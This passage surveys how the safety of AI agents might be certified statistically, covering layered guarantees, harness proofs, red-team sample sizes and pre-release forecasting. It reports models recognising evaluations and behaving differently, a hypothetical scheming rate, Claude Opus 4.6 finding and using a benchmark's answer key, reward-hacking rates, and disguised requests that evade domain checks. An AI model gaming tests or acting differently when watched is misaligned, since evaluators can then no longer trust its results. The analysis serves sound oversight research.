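| Operational | Whether the robot is within its operating domain | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Whether each movement is safe as it happens | Stops for a resident in the corridor and limits the force of the arm |

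Each layer has a contract under which its guarantee holds with a stated probability if its assumption holds. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. For example, the operational layer's assumption is that the plan targets only authorised rooms, which is the guarantee of the layer before it.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no design with fewer layers is adequate, because the information for each check arrives at a different time. A designer who merges two layers either leaves something unchecked or rebuilds the missing layer inside another one. They assume much of this conclusion when they define three kinds of safety and require a check for each at its own time. The refund agent doesn't control physical machinery, so its developer would have to decide what the functional layer means for payments.

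If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(safe) ≥ max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2).

If each of the three layers works with probability 0.99, their failure probabilities of 0.01 add up to 0.03. By the union bound, the agent is then safe with probability at least 0.97, even if the layers' failures are related. If each layer works with probability below two-thirds, the bound guarantees nothing.

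Bensalem and colleagues assign the robot's three layers illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a bound of 0.77. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62. Improving both other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

The chain rule gives the exact probability instead of a lower limit:

P(safe) = p₁ × P(2 holds, given that 1 holds) × P(3 holds, given that 1 and 2 hold).

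A good user layer may remove plans that would have caused trouble later, so the conditional probabilities can be higher than the separate ones. Multiplying conditional probabilities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 gives 0.857. Bensalem and colleagues also calculate the same probability from how often the layers fail together, and get 0.826. Both formulas are exact, so the two sets of illustrative inputs can't describe the same robot, and a developer with real data would have to reconcile the two sets.

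As with the brake, measuring the layers separately takes more tasks than measuring them together. A joint test needs 2,995 failure-free tasks to show at 95% confidence that the agent fails in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. With separate tests, each of the three layers would need a limit of 1 in 3,000, and α would also be split three ways, so each layer would need about 12,300 failure-free tasks.

Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas a target for certification and acknowledge that nobody can yet issue certificates based on them. Several problems remain open:

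- Each step of a task depends on everything the model has read and written so far, so the steps are not independent trials. Existing statistical methods handle parts of this problem but not all of it.
- The uncertainty in each layer's estimate widens the uncertainty of the whole.
- If one language model serves several layers, they tend to fail together. This makes the first bound too pessimistic, because a task with two failures counts twice. It would be dangerous, however, to count on one such layer to catch another's mistakes.
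- When conditions change, the guarantee should weaken gradually instead of disappearing. That requires a measure of how far a plan is from an acceptable one, and nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of text.
- In a group of agents, one agent's messages can mislead another even if no single message looks malicious.

### How a guarantee runs out during a long task

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, study the program between the model and its tools, which they call the harness. At each step the model proposes an action, which the harness can accept, rewrite, delay or block before the tool or the environment reacts.

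The proof that the harness keeps the agent safe starts with the set of all acceptable states. It removes every state in which the model could make a proposal that leaves the harness with no safe response to the environment's worst possible reaction. It repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. From any remaining state, the harness can keep the agent safe indefinitely, provided that the model's proposals and the environment's reactions stay within the assumed range.

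The harness must give the same response in any two situations that it can't tell apart. Suppose the payment system sends the same acknowledgement whether or not a refund went through. Retrying could refund the customer twice, and moving on could leave the customer without a refund, so the only safe response is to wait.

Zhong and Zhu also derive a limit for cases in which the assumptions sometimes fail. If they fail at step t with a probability of at most εₜ, then over H steps

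P(unsafe) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H.

The union bound extends the brake's rule, P(unsafe) ≤ P(A fails), to a sequence of steps. The probability of an unsafe outcome is at most the sum of the probabilities that A fails at each step, whether or not the steps are independent. If that probability is 10⁻⁴ per step, the bound is 0.1 over 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps it reaches 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

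Zhong and Zhu warn against setting εₜ to the failure frequency from one experiment. They also note that the sum doesn't cover types of failure missing from the model, because their probabilities are unknown. As with the brake, it is easier to treat a whole task as one trial and count the tasks in which any assumption fails.

Zhong and Zhu had models from three families propose updates to a simulated service with two servers. The harness had to send each update to whichever server was in charge and ensure that it took effect exactly once. They ran 450 episodes with a complete harness and repeated them with one of the harness's abilities removed at a time. In 22 of the 450, the model's proposals fell outside the assumed range, for example by repeating a finished update. The table covers the other 428.

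| Harness | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 428 |
| Doesn't know which server is in charge | 0 | 0 |
| Can reach only one server | 0 | 410 |
| Can't check whether an update took effect | 0 | 410, none of which it could confirm |

A certification case for an agent needs a separate claim that the agent finishes its tasks, because a system can be safe simply by doing nothing, like a car that brakes permanently. For example, a harness that couldn't identify which server was in charge was perfectly safe because it never acted.

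The 22 excluded episodes matter most for a confidence bound. If the 450 episodes were independent and typical of use, then with 95% confidence, the proof's assumptions fail in at most about 7% of tasks. The proof guarantees nothing in those tasks. The experiment ended each excluded episode when an assumption failed, so it doesn't show how many would have caused harm.

### Whether anyone can trust the world model

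Some researchers want to extend proof from tool calls to an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm.

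The main dispute is whether the world model can be accurate enough. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees wherever engineers can achieve them, but they don't expect them for a whole agent. A language model can respond differently to the same instruction, and noisy sensors and changing conditions weaken any guarantee derived from a formal model. They add that a simulation run before the agent acts has all the limitations of the world model it uses.

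The objection that responses vary is a weak one against Dalrymple and colleagues, since a proof can establish a probability. The objection about the world model is stronger, because a proof doesn't reveal errors in the model it relies on, as the example of the oversized tyres showed.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an agent's actions against many hypotheses about the world instead of relying on a single model. The check would block an action if a plausible but pessimistic hypothesis predicts too much risk. This helps when nobody knows which hypothesis is right, but the true one must be among those considered.

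The seriousness of the problem depends on where the agent acts. The refund agent changes a ledger, and engineers can inspect the ledger's code and test whether the ledger matches their model of it. To prove that an answer about chemistry will not help a poisoner, they would need a model of what readers will do with the answer, so for now developers have to sample such answers instead.

### What a clean red-team record establishes

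In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, often with a fixed set of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint of July 2026, calculates how much a result should change an assessor's mind. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(result, if the risk is elevated) / P(result, if the risk is acceptable).

The assessor multiplies the earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ. Suppose a model with elevated risk gives harmful answers at rate p, and an acceptable one at the lower rate rp. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer,

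Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, which compares a harm rate with half that rate. For 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77, so an assessor who began with even odds would still assign a 44% probability to the higher rate.

To reduce Λ to a chosen value τ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)].

| What a clean record should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
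|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Reduce them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Reduce them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Exclude the harm rate at the 5% level | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The last row uses the earlier formula for failure-free tests, not the likelihood ratio. Passing 299 prompts without a failure lowers the odds of a 1% failure rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of only 4.5, because a model with the lower rate would also often fail at least once in 299 prompts.

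Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 trials without harm can't halve the odds. Halving the odds is a weak standard, and a hundredfold reduction is possible only if the harm rate is at least about 1 in 11,000. If a catastrophic kind of misuse is rarer than that, the developer needs other evidence, such as a proven restriction on what the agent can do.

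The standard should depend on the stakes. If an authority starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule requires those odds to fall by a factor of a hundred.

Kaur also audited eight published test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven have more than the 299 prompts needed to exclude a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. The suites are less suited to comparing models. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model.

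The audit is based only on the number of prompts and on assumed harm rates. The suites also measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. The largest consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and the smallest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. A clean result on either would not give an upper bound on how often the model produces harmful answers.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds of elevated risk fall ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. Developers have to try the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe and estimate how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. A campaign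 counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert learns from each answer.

### Attackers and shared weaknesses

Some users of an agent study it to find out when it fails, which pedestrians don't do with a car's brakes. If each attempt to make the agent fail has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that some published attack success rates count single attempts while others count the best of several. They argue that such a rate estimates a well-defined quantity only if testers have specified which attacks they sample from, what counts as success and the conditions of the attacks. Even then, an automated judge's verdicts are often a poor measure of success as the testers defined it.

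Copies of an agent also share one model, so a prompt that defeats one copy will probably work on the others, and once someone publishes it, thousands of people can use it the next day. The failure rate can then jump even though the software hasn't changed. A confidence bound doesn't cover this increase, because the requests no longer follow the profile that testers sampled.

In a study cited by Bensalem and colleagues, language models missed about 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, but about 71% when the researchers disguised the requests. The illustrative probability of 0.90 for the robot's operational layer is for a purpose-built check with no attackers. If disguised requests caused that check to miss 71% as well, the layer's probability would fall to 0.29 and the bound for the whole robot would fall from 0.77 to 0.16.

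Prompts written for testing may also differ from what people ask. Kaur compared two well-known test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the suites represent real attacks.

### When a model recognises a test

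Unlike a neural network that processes camera images, a language model may pick up signs that a task is artificial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some of the most advanced systems have recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a wider gap between pre-release test results and real-world behaviour.

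In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) define the differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety case allows up to 10%. If recognising tests lowers the model's rate of scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. Running more tests would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not correct for the differential.

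An average score can't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it can recognise a test. Suppose one model behaves well in every recognisable test and badly in every realistic one, while another behaves well half the time in both. On an equal mixture of the two kinds of test, both models score 50%. To tell them apart, testers have to report the results for each kind of test separately and compare them.

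According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised it was being tested in about 26% of the problems on one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Suppose a model recognises 26% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If recognition is unrelated to how the model would otherwise have behaved, an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate has to rise to 1 in 740. This correction is small, but it rests on a doubtful assumption. If the model mainly recognises the tests that offer an opportunity for serious harm, passing every test may provide no evidence about such harm.

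A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less when the task itself causes that suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model given the same high-stakes task in real use would probably suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test could still be representative. An artificial environment that never occurs in real use is the greater problem.

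An incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026 shows how an unlisted assumption can fail. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, inferred from the form of the questions that they came from a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. A BrowseComp score measures research ability only if the model can't access the answers. The certification case should list this condition as an assumption, and testers should monitor it during every run.

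Some claims hold despite these problems. A dangerous answer in a test shows that the model can produce one. An upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs also holds if the behaviour is at least as likely in the test as in use. The evidence is weakest for claims that a model rarely deceives or hides its abilities, because a model has the strongest incentive to suppress those behaviours in a test.

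### What developers can forecast and publish

One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a randomly chosen user message, and let the new model write the next response. An automated grader counts the harmful or deceptive responses, and their rate is the forecast for the new model.

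Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test and real environments, especially in how tools behave.

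Overall, the method did no better than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did beat that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An authority most needs to know about changes this large before a release.

A developer can allow for a known forecasting error by testing more samples. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 despite a 21-fold error, the simulated failure rate must be at most 1 in 21,000, and showing this takes about 63,000 independent responses without a failure. More than a million conversations are available, so this is feasible. With 1.3 million independent trials, Kaur's boundary for halving the odds would also drop to about one in a million. The number of samples is then a smaller obstacle than how realistic they are, and nobody knows whether the next forecast will be wrong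 by more than a factor of 21.

The results are harder to apply to agents because the main analysis covers single responses in ChatGPT and excludes traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex. The forecast and the rate measured after release also depend on the same grader, so if it misses a kind of harm, both leave that harm out and the forecast will still look accurate.

Williams and colleagues want developers to fix the definitions and the grader and forecast each rate before release, then repeat the measurement after release and publish how far off the forecasts were. An authority could use this record of a developer's accuracy when judging that developer's next safety case.

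Kaur asks for details that would let others calculate a bound: the number of independent trials, the number of failures, what counts as one trial, and how often the same procedure exposes a model known to be unsafe. In a preliminary review of nine published documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. That result, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was four failures in 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The report didn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate from it how often a user would have received one.
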